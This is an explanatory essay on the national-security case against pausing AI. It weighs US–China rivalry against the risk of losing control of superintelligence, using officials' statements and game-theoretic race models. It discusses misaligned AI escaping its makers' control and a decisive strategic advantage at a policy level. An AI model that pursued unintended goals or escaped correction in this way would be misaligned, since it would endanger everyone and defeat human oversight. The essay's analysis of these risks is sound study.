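# National-security trust in the state and distrust of foreign rivals in AI policy

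## What is the national-security case against pausing AI?

The national-security case against pausing AI, or "the China argument" for short, is that the United States must not stop building more capable AI systems, because China would keep building them. Officials, members of Congress and company executives use it in reply to people who think AI is becoming dangerous and want to stop development temporarily. In this debate, a pause means a halt to training new and more capable systems. People could keep using existing ones, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*.

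Vice President JD Vance gave a compact version in May 2025, in an interview in Rome with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist. Douthat asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance first answered, according to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, that he did not know. Then he gave the reason for his doubt. If America stops, he asked, "does the People’s Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", in the wording that Wiaterek reproduces in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*

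Sixteen months later, House Speaker Mike Johnson showed no such doubt. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the frontier companies that build the most capable models, had just called for slower progress. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported that Johnson told reporters on September 15, 2026 that there could be no moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China". In his view, companies could slow down if they liked, but the government didn't need to tell them to.

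Neither man spelled out the whole argument. It needs at least four premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide the balance of power between states.
2. If the United States stops, China will continue.
3. A Chinese victory would be very bad.
4. The American state would use the same power acceptably.

### Does advanced AI decide the balance of power?

Premise 1 has a modest version and a strong one, and speakers often switch between them. The modest version is that AI is a very useful technology. Vance said in May 2026 that President Trump wants to win the race because AI will be an important tool for the economy and the military, Catholic Review reported. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly says that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

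The strong version of the case concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to allow "complete world domination". In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz observes that people who want America to race seldom use Bostrom's phrase but mean much the same thing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which did a lot to spread the argument.

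Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the reasoning behind this case from the writings of people who accept it, and call it the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of AI research, so human experts will no longer limit the pace. Each system would then help build a better one, which would do the next round of research faster. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would keep widening the gap between the leading country and the one behind. Even a short lead, measured by the time a rival would need to match the leader's best models, would soon become impossible to close.

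The leader then uses its AI researchers to develop weapons. Amadori and colleagues mention cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. With these, the leader could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and force every other AI program to shut down. A shortage of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, might slow this process, but holders of the doctrine expect AI to ease the shortage by designing better chips.

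Some people who take this seriously don't think it is the most likely future. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, presents it as one of several possible worlds in PBS's *Fmr National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US*. He says that even in that world, the winner would take a great deal but not quite everything.

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, arguing that a lead in AI does not last because the knowledge behind it leaks. Their best example is o1, the "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also copy by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented more than 16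 million exchanges that three Chinese companies ran through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson expect recursive self-improvement to have diminishing returns, with chips and electricity as the eventual limits. They add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so even a very good hacker might fail to reach them.

Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who has a related doubt. Wang thinks Chinese labs are behind, but not by years, so the United States would not be alone in having superintelligence for long unless its advantage were decisive at once. The comparison is with the atomic bomb, on which America soon lost its monopoly. Sam Roggeveen, the institute's commentator, argues that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first, but that coming second or third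 during the Cold War mattered much less. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on which of those two situations the United States and China are now in.

Dominating another country is also difficult. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still failed to impose the governments it wanted.

These objections are good if the contest is slow, but weaker if it is fast. People did most of the research in the o1 episode, so its four-month lag is poor evidence about a contest in which machines do the research. Anthropic already treats that possibility as a practical matter and is trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help develop its successor, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. The strong version of premise 1 therefore remains open. If AI is merely very useful, it is like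 any other industry in which a country would like to lead, and Arbel and Tokson are right that governments regulate those all the time. Only something close to a decisive strategic advantage could justify ruling out a pause regardless of the danger.

### Would China continue?

Premise 2 is most plausible if only one country pauses, but hardly anyone proposes that. In Alexander's satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, one speaker keeps suggesting a negotiated pause that binds both countries, and the other keeps answering that it would be mad for America to stop by itself. Pause AI, the largest activist group in the field, asks for an international treaty that China would also sign.

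The case against a mutual pause, which countries enter by agreement, needs a different premise, that China would refuse to sign or would sign and cheat. The possibility of cheating raises the question of verification, or how to check that each party keeps its word. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause by the United States alone but would back one that included China and that outsiders could verify, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He thinks such an agreement is very unlikely, and even less likely to last.

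Amodei expects pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, to be more practical than a pause. Besides the 14-day wait, Anthropic paced its own work by postponing the main training run for its next top model, 杨 reports. It moved the run from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei also wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on recursive self-improvement.

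Premise 2 also treats China's behavior as fixed, when American behavior may be part of its cause. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to others, who arm in response and leave everyone less safe. Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race creates such a dilemma, since each side takes the other's investment as evidence that the race is real. The premise could still be true, because a rival that has already started racing may continue whatever its original reason. But "China will continue" is partly a prediction about what the United States will do.

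### Whose victory would be worse?

People state premise 3 with the most feeling. They fear a permanent defeat. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, if China reached superintelligence first, it might set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. Past tyrannies ended because their subjects rebelled or their enemies won, but a government with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from either. In the chapter outline that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) posted, Aschenbrenner therefore holds that the free world's "very survival" is at stake.

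That fear supports racing only if premise 4 also holds, and it usually goes unstated. The same technology would remove the same checks on an American government. Mateusz worries that it could concentrate power in a small class of officials and AI developers and erode the democracy the race was meant to protect. President Trump is unusual in stating the premise outright. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, which he said the country has, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Vance was more modest in Rome, where he said that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the pope would.

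### Three policies, in many mixtures

People who accept the China argument tend to favor some combination of three policies. The first is a government-led project, in which the state directs the development of the most advanced AI and merges companies into the effort or hires them for it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI with general human ability, and Aschenbrenner expects some such project by 2027 or 2028. The second is export controls, which restrict a rival's compute by legally limiting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to it. The third is company–state partnership, in which the companies stay private but are closely tied to the government. The voluntary security review of new models that Washington introduced in August 2026 is a mild example.

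Supporting one of these policies does not mean supporting the others. Johnson wants companies to regulate themselves. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said industry should get "a kind of Manhattan Project going" to work out its own rules. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that Amodei lists chip export controls among the ways to slow AI down worldwide, along with national regulation and limits on distillation. In a December 2026 interview with Popli, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and an end to chip sales to China (*Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). So someone can distrust China without accepting the China argument.

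### What the premises leave out

The argument also depends on people being able to control the AI, which none of the four premises addresses. Amadori and colleagues identify the central assumption of the dominance doctrine as the belief that the people who build superintelligence will be able to keep it under their control. Without this assumption, much the same forecast of rapid progress leads to what they call the extinction doctrine, in which humanity loses control and nobody wins.

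A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and in the worst case people can no longer stop or correct it. Some who favor speed acknowledge this risk and accept it. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into military systems, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Aschenbrenner (2024) calls controlling superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem.

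Anyone weighing a pause therefore relies on three separate beliefs: how likely misalignment is, how far to trust their own state with great power, and how bad and how likely a rival's victory would be. These beliefs can vary independently. Trump trusts the American presidency and calls the alarm about AI a hoax. Vance fears China and doubts his own government's moral capacity. Mateusz doubts that AI would soon give the United States a decisive victory, but still thinks it might cause a catastrophe.

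People can easily answer a question about one risk with a belief about another. Douthat's question to Vance supposed that AI was already getting out of control, and Vance answered by talking about China. But an out-of-control American system would endanger Americans too, and the prospect of a Chinese one does not make it safer.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a version of this divide over AI that could automate scientific and technological research in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). In the "competition" frame, the most important question is which government or company gets this AI first, and whether it is authoritarian. That is a reason to speed up the better country's AI development and take a hard line abroad. In the "caution" frame, how and when the AI arrives matters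 most, and the main thing to avoid is haste. That is a reason to slow down and build trust between the major powers.

Karnofsky put serious weight on both the threat from rivals and the danger of the technology itself, but feared that people would overrate competition. He suggested that helping the good side beat the bad side stirs people more than avoiding an impersonal disaster, and that they tend to be overconfident about which side is good (he could not name a government that he felt great about). Speeding up AI is also lucrative and exciting work, and a hostile country is easier to fear than a badly designed machine. This is armchair psychology, for which Karnofsky offered no data. Even if it is right, the competition frame could still be correct, since people can reach a true conclusion for poor reasons. It is useful as a warning that beliefs about a rival might crowd out beliefs about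 the technology.

Karnofsky argues that the choice between the frames depends heavily on how hard it is to prevent misalignment. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it, and it matters enormously who that is. If it is very hard, racing makes the worst outcome more likely for everyone. Expert opinion was little help because estimates varied so widely. In an informal survey Karnofsky cited of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ran from under 5 percent to over 95 percent.

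Karnofsky also allowed that each frame can lead to the conclusion usually drawn from the other. For example, a cautious person might want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a long enough lead to use some of it for safety work.

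## When does fear of a rival outweigh fear of losing control of AI?

Karnofsky argued that the choice between competition and caution depends heavily on how hard AI is to control. Mathematical models can make that trade-off more exact. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety.

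### How enmity uses up safety

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the teams dislike one another's success. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

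Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Every team has a reason to keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ is at least as large as en, no team cuts safety at all.

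When μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of only 0.5, it is zero. A higher μ also lowers the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, it is 50 percent if teams know no one's capability, and 67 percent if each knows its own or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to go fast enough that the runner-up won't take the extra risk needed to overtake it. Its safety level is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is enmity. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety if enmity is 0.5, but a safety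 level of only one half if enmity is 1. So in this model, people who favor racing are right that a lead can make the leader safer, but how much safer depends on enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. A government-led project would merge some teams by bringing American companies together. But if it also made the two countries more hostile, much of the benefit could disappear. In their model, when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 60 percent with five teams and an enmity of 0.5, and still 50 percent with two national projects and an enmity of 1.

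The model is less useful for thinking about a pause, because every team in it is always racing. It also fixes the value of a team's own success at 1, so it cannot represent people who distrust their own government.

### A worked example

A simple example with illustrative numbers can include both a pause and distrust of one's own state. From the American point of view, it has three possible outcomes: a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, worth 0; a U.S. win, worth u; and a Chinese win, worth v. A higher u means more trust in one's own state. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is m.

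- **Both countries race.** If there is no catastrophe, the United States wins 80 percent of the time. Racing is worth (1 − m)(0.8u + 0.2v).
- **The United States pauses and China breaks the agreement.** The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and otherwise China wins 80 percent of the time. This is worth 0.8(0.2u + 0.8v).
- **Both countries keep the pause.** The chance of catastrophe falls to 5 percent, but the United States loses some of its lead and wins only 60 percent of the remaining cases. This is worth 0.95(0.6u + 0.4v).

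Someone might trust the American state completely (u = 1), think a Chinese victory would be very bad but better than a catastrophe (v = 0.2), and put the risk from racing at 30 percent (m = 0.3). For them, racing is worth 0.588, a pause that both sides keep is worth 0.646, and a pause that China breaks is worth 0.288. Pausing is slightly better than racing if China complies but much worse if it doesn't. If the chance that China complies is p, pausing is worth 0.646p + 0.288(1 − p), which exceeds 0.588 only if p is above 84 percent.

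The table shows how the answer moves when one belief changes at a time.

| Belief that changes | Race | Pause that China breaks | Pause that both keep | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (u = 1, v = 0.2, m = 0.3) | 0.588 | 0.288 | 0.646 | 84% |
| Racing is more dangerous (m = 0.5) | 0.420 | 0.288 | 0.646 | 37% |
| Less trust in one's own state (u = 0.5) | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.361 | 65% |
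| Less fear of the rival (v = 0.8) | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.874 | Any |
| Rival's victory as bad as catastrophe (v = 0) | 0.560 | 0.160 | 0.570 | 98% |

Less trust in one's own state has the same effect here as less fear of a rival. Because a catastrophe is assigned a value of zero, the choice depends only on the ratio of v to u. Halving u therefore has the same effect as doubling v, and someone with u = 1 and v = 0.4 also needs a 65 percent chance of compliance. Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' work corresponds to 1 − v/u, which is 0.8 in the first row of the table. An American who loses faith in Washington should become readier to pause, just like one who comes to think better of Beijing.

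With u = 1 and v = 0.2, if the danger of misalignment, m, is below about 23 percent, racing is better than even a pause that China is certain to keep, because pausing gives up part of the US lead. If m is above about 66 percent, pausing is better even if China is certain to break the agreement. Trust in Chinese compliance affects the choice only when m is between those two figures. For people who fear China less, this range is lower and narrower, running from about 9 to 30 percent when v = 0.8.

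The example favors pausing because it holds the risk after a broken pause at 20 percent, even in the row where racing carries a 50 percent risk. If China running alone were as dangerous as a race, pausing would require 52 percent compliance in the second row instead of 37, and 29 percent in the fourth. The first row would hardly change, at 85 percent.

### When misalignment drops out of the calculation

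Suppose that the danger is the same whoever builds superintelligence first, and that the United States is considering a unilateral pause. Racing is worth (1 − m)(0.8u + 0.2v), and stopping alone is worth (1 − m)(0.2u + 0.8v). The factor (1 − m) cancels, so racing is better whenever u is larger than v, for any m below 1. In that case, the United States should refuse to stop alone whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 90 percent.

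Vance's question to Douthat about whether China would pause too is strongest if a Chinese system would be just as likely to escape control. In that case, an American pause wouldn't protect Americans from misaligned AI, and it would make a Chinese victory more likely.

But the cancellation holds only if stopping alone doesn't change the risk. If one country stopped, the other might be more careful because it would have no close rival. Or China might be more reckless than the United States, which would strengthen the case for racing. The cancellation also doesn't apply to a mutual pause, which is meant to reduce the risk for both countries.

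Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a similar assumption in their model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organization RAND. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for people in most economic and military work. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the risk of catastrophe, and the loss is no higher if both accelerate. A country whose rival has already accelerated therefore does not reduce this loss by being careful, so it should accelerate too.

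If the rival is careful, the answer depends on how large the risk is. Let x be the chance that a careful country still beats an accelerating one. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A − B is the difference between first and second place. If x is 0.2, the gain is 30 percent of that difference. When the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual care. When c is larger than the gain, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable but mutual care is better for both.

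In a version with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when careful development brings high returns in the meantime and artificial general intelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given round. This makes it harder for governments to cooperate at the last moment, when the final prize matters more than the interim returns. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

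Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, said the risk of catastrophe would have to be "well north of 50%" to outweigh the fear of a rival. Ash argues that nuclear weapons can sit unused as a deterrent, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that kept its promise not to build one would have no way to respond if its rival broke the same promise. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, replies with a small model. A country's payoff is 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, W if it wins the race, and −D if there is a catastrophe. The country does better not to cheat on a mutual pause when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad.

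How bad it would be to lose to a rival affects how sure each side must be that the other is complying, though it doesn't appear in that formula. Suppose the risk is 15 percent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. On the post's assumptions, a country needs to be about 63 percent sure that its rival is complying if defeat is as bad as victory is good, and about 84 percent sure if defeat is five times as bad. So Ash's fear of a secret rival project is a good reason to demand strong verification, but it doesn't show that a country would want to cheat on a pause it knew its rival was keeping.

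The disagreement is about how much victory and a pause are each worth. One commenter on the post objected that victory might be as good as extinction is bad, to someone who cares about everything a civilization could later achieve, and that leaders might hope to live much longer with superintelligence than without it. The post also assumes that a pause preserves the world as it is. In the worked example above, a pause only delays the contest, and somebody eventually wins. People who see a pause this way will want a better reason to give up a lead.

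### When self-interest favors a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a selfish state would want to stop racing. Critics of a pause usually assume that it never would. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing brings a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its superintelligence, and pausing brings none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

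The most important variable is C, the cost of losing control relative to the value of a safe win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, since extinction might be much worse than defeat. Another variable, σ (sigma), measures uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. When σ is small, a little extra speed greatly raises a country's chance of winning. If σ = 0.1 and two equal countries compete, one that races while the other pauses wins about 82 percent of the time.

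A state should join a pause that its rival keeps if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both do the same. It should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

With two equal countries, a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, in what Roussel and colleagues call the Preemption world, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in the Trust world, each country wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each would pause whatever the other did. A smaller prize makes pausing easier, and at W = 0.7 the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when σ = 0.2 and W = 1.

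Unequal countries may end up in a fourth world, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause, and W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Subversion occurs when C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6. The leader gains little from extra speed, while the laggard can catch up by taking risks that the leader refuses. This should worry Americans who want a pause while the United States is ahead, because the country behind is more tempted to cheat.

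Supporters of racing can accept the algebra and still favor racing, because they may put C below the threshold, and the model doesn't determine C. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, along with polls showing public alarm and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is decent evidence about researchers and the public but weaker evidence about the beliefs of the people who would order a pause, and much of it predates the second Trump administration. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, the researchers accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which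 published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. That doesn't affect the equations, but it is a reason to look closely at the figures used in them.

A critic could also dispute the model's definition of a pause. Even if both countries pause, one can still build superintelligence and win, with no chance of losing control. This is closer to very careful development than to a halt, so the model supports pacing more directly than stopping. Someone who thinks careful development would still be dangerous, or that a pause would produce little safety research, should expect a smaller benefit from pausing. The model also includes only one contest, which ends when one country succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing country might go on to build its own superintelligence, which would add another chance of disaster.

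### Do the premises for racing defeat themselves?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the racers' own premises. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with their own survival. A country in a race would then have to get past three dangers, one after another.

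The race to build superintelligence could start a war. A nuclear power that expects its rival to gain the ability to disarm it has reason to attack data centers and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then the contest is too close to leave time for safety. The United States also won't keep its lead if China can steal the research, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

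The race also makes loss of control more likely and more harmful. A system that can defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to arrive suddenly, since gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but they argue that a sudden jump would leave people the least time to develop new control methods and would be most likely to make old ones stop working.

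Finally, even a controlled superintelligence would threaten democracy at home, as Mateusz also fears. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, a game with the same structure as the Trust world above. Both countries would rather hold back together than race, and each races only because it expects the other to. Grace (2026) makes a related point without game theory in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, writing that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

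A supporter of racing can reject Katzke and Futerman's argument at several points. Someone who wants AI leadership for ordinary economic and military reasons does not accept the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman would reply that this person has a reason to keep a general technological lead, but not to race for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that if both governments understood superintelligence well enough to fear it, they would also understand that a lead of months could permanently settle the balance of power. He thinks any arms control agreement would then be very unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy.

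Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the case for racing holds up. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which will either escape control or give China a decisive strategic advantage. If the United States considers loss of control and a decisive Chinese advantage equally bad, it should go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20. The example leaves out cooperation, which they think changes the answer.

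The answer depends on how strong the two countries' fears are. Katzke and Futerman observe that verification needn't be perfect, because a country should cooperate once it is confident enough of the other's good faith. But they also assume that a state regards falling under a rival's total power as the worst possible outcome, as bad as extinction. Under that assumption (v = 0, the last row of the table above), cooperating requires 98 percent confidence if the risk from racing is 30 percent, and 59 percent confidence if the risk is 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is therefore much stronger for people who think a race would probably end in disaster than for people who think it might. Moderate pessimists who dread Chinese rule could accept that the race is a trust dilemma and still refuse to sign an agreement.

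### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list a slightly different set of dangers: the United States could be overtaken, it could trigger a war, or humanity could lose control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one country can win an AI race, and that it may not be the United States. Supporters of racing already fear being overtaken, and will answer that this is a reason to go faster. The worked example supports them, since the American chance of winning falls from 80 to 60 percent even when both countries keep the pause. The risk of losing counts against racing only if American haste pushes China into a race it would otherwise avoid. Rendall and colleagues believe this could happen, because they doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence yet.

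They describe several ways a race could lead to war before anyone has superintelligence. Countries may hand more nuclear decisions to machines to save time. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may believe it would win. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the United States and China might fight over the island anyway. Even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis.

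They are much less sure than Katzke and Futerman about deliberate attacks on a rival's AI program. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, sabotage may not work, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over data centers that look harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could protect a nuclear deterrent. A supporter of racing can cite all of these points. But if Fearon is right, winning the race also matters less, since a country that keeps its deterrent has much less to fear from coming second.

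Rendall and colleagues think loss of control is the most important danger. A race leaves less time for work on misalignment, diverts money and researchers from it, and makes it harder for Americans and Chinese to collaborate on it. The least careful competitor may also determine the outcome for everyone. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. That choice can be rational in the worked example, where an American with v = 0.2 who put the risk at 20 percent would rather race than join a pause that China was certain to keep.

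The main reply, which Karnofsky allowed for, is that a lead can provide time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to "cash in" some of its lead when the danger is greatest, and to negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues think the plan depends on too many things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking during the race and then either accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses. The American government would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They prefer safety research that other countries can use. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence,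 so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. This would matter even for a unilateral pause. If a country used the pause to make its rival's AI safer, the danger would no longer be the same whether or not it paused, and m would not cancel in the arithmetic above.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the safety of a team in the lead, Δ/e, divides the size of the lead by enmity, which suggests another difficulty with Aschenbrenner's plan. The runner-up's enmity is what matters, because the leader has to stay fast enough to discourage a competitor who fears its victory. Katzke and Futerman point out that China has reason for such fear, since Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The more China fears what the United States would do with a victory, the larger the lead the United States needs before it can slow down.

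## Would China refuse to slow down?

All of these calculations depend on a guess about what China would do. People who reject a pause usually treat it as obvious that China would refuse to slow down, and much of what Chinese officials and scientists have said about slowing AI since September 2026 does sound like a refusal. But "China would refuse" can mean several things, with different consequences for American policy.

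A country refuses a pause if it would keep training more capable models even when its rival offered to stop too. It races to superintelligence if it concentrates money, chips and researchers on getting there first. It follows closely if it copies what the leader has shown to work and stays some months behind. A close follower may have no plan to build superintelligence and still reject limits that would keep it in second place, and a racing country might welcome a pause if it expects to lose.

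### What Beijing said in September

Beijing heard the American calls for an AI slowdown together with a call to hold China back. In an essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, but also that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

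Two days later, Reuters asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, about the executives' appeal. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), Guo called for open and inclusive AI development and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. He did not say whether China would slow down. Stan reported that the commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script.

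The ministry's tone changed the next day, when Bloomberg asked for a clarification. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that AI's speed made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, 2026). He pointed to the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before with an updated list of risks and recommended countermeasures. He still did not say whether China would slow down.

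These answers reject the American proposal but don't rule out a mutual pause, which nobody had offered. They are weak evidence either way, since a government could give them whether it was keeping its options open or had already decided to continue. Other Chinese policies are harder to reconcile with a pause. At a BRICS summit that same weekend, President Xi Jinping proposed an initiative on open-source AI and promised to help other developing countries build their own capacity. A country that wants to supply AI to much of the world has a commercial and diplomatic reason to keep improving it.

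### What the advisers said in Hong Kong

Chinese scientists gave a fuller answer on December 2, 2026, at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, days after Amodei and Altman published new essays about the pace of AI. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relay the South China Morning Post's report of the exchange.

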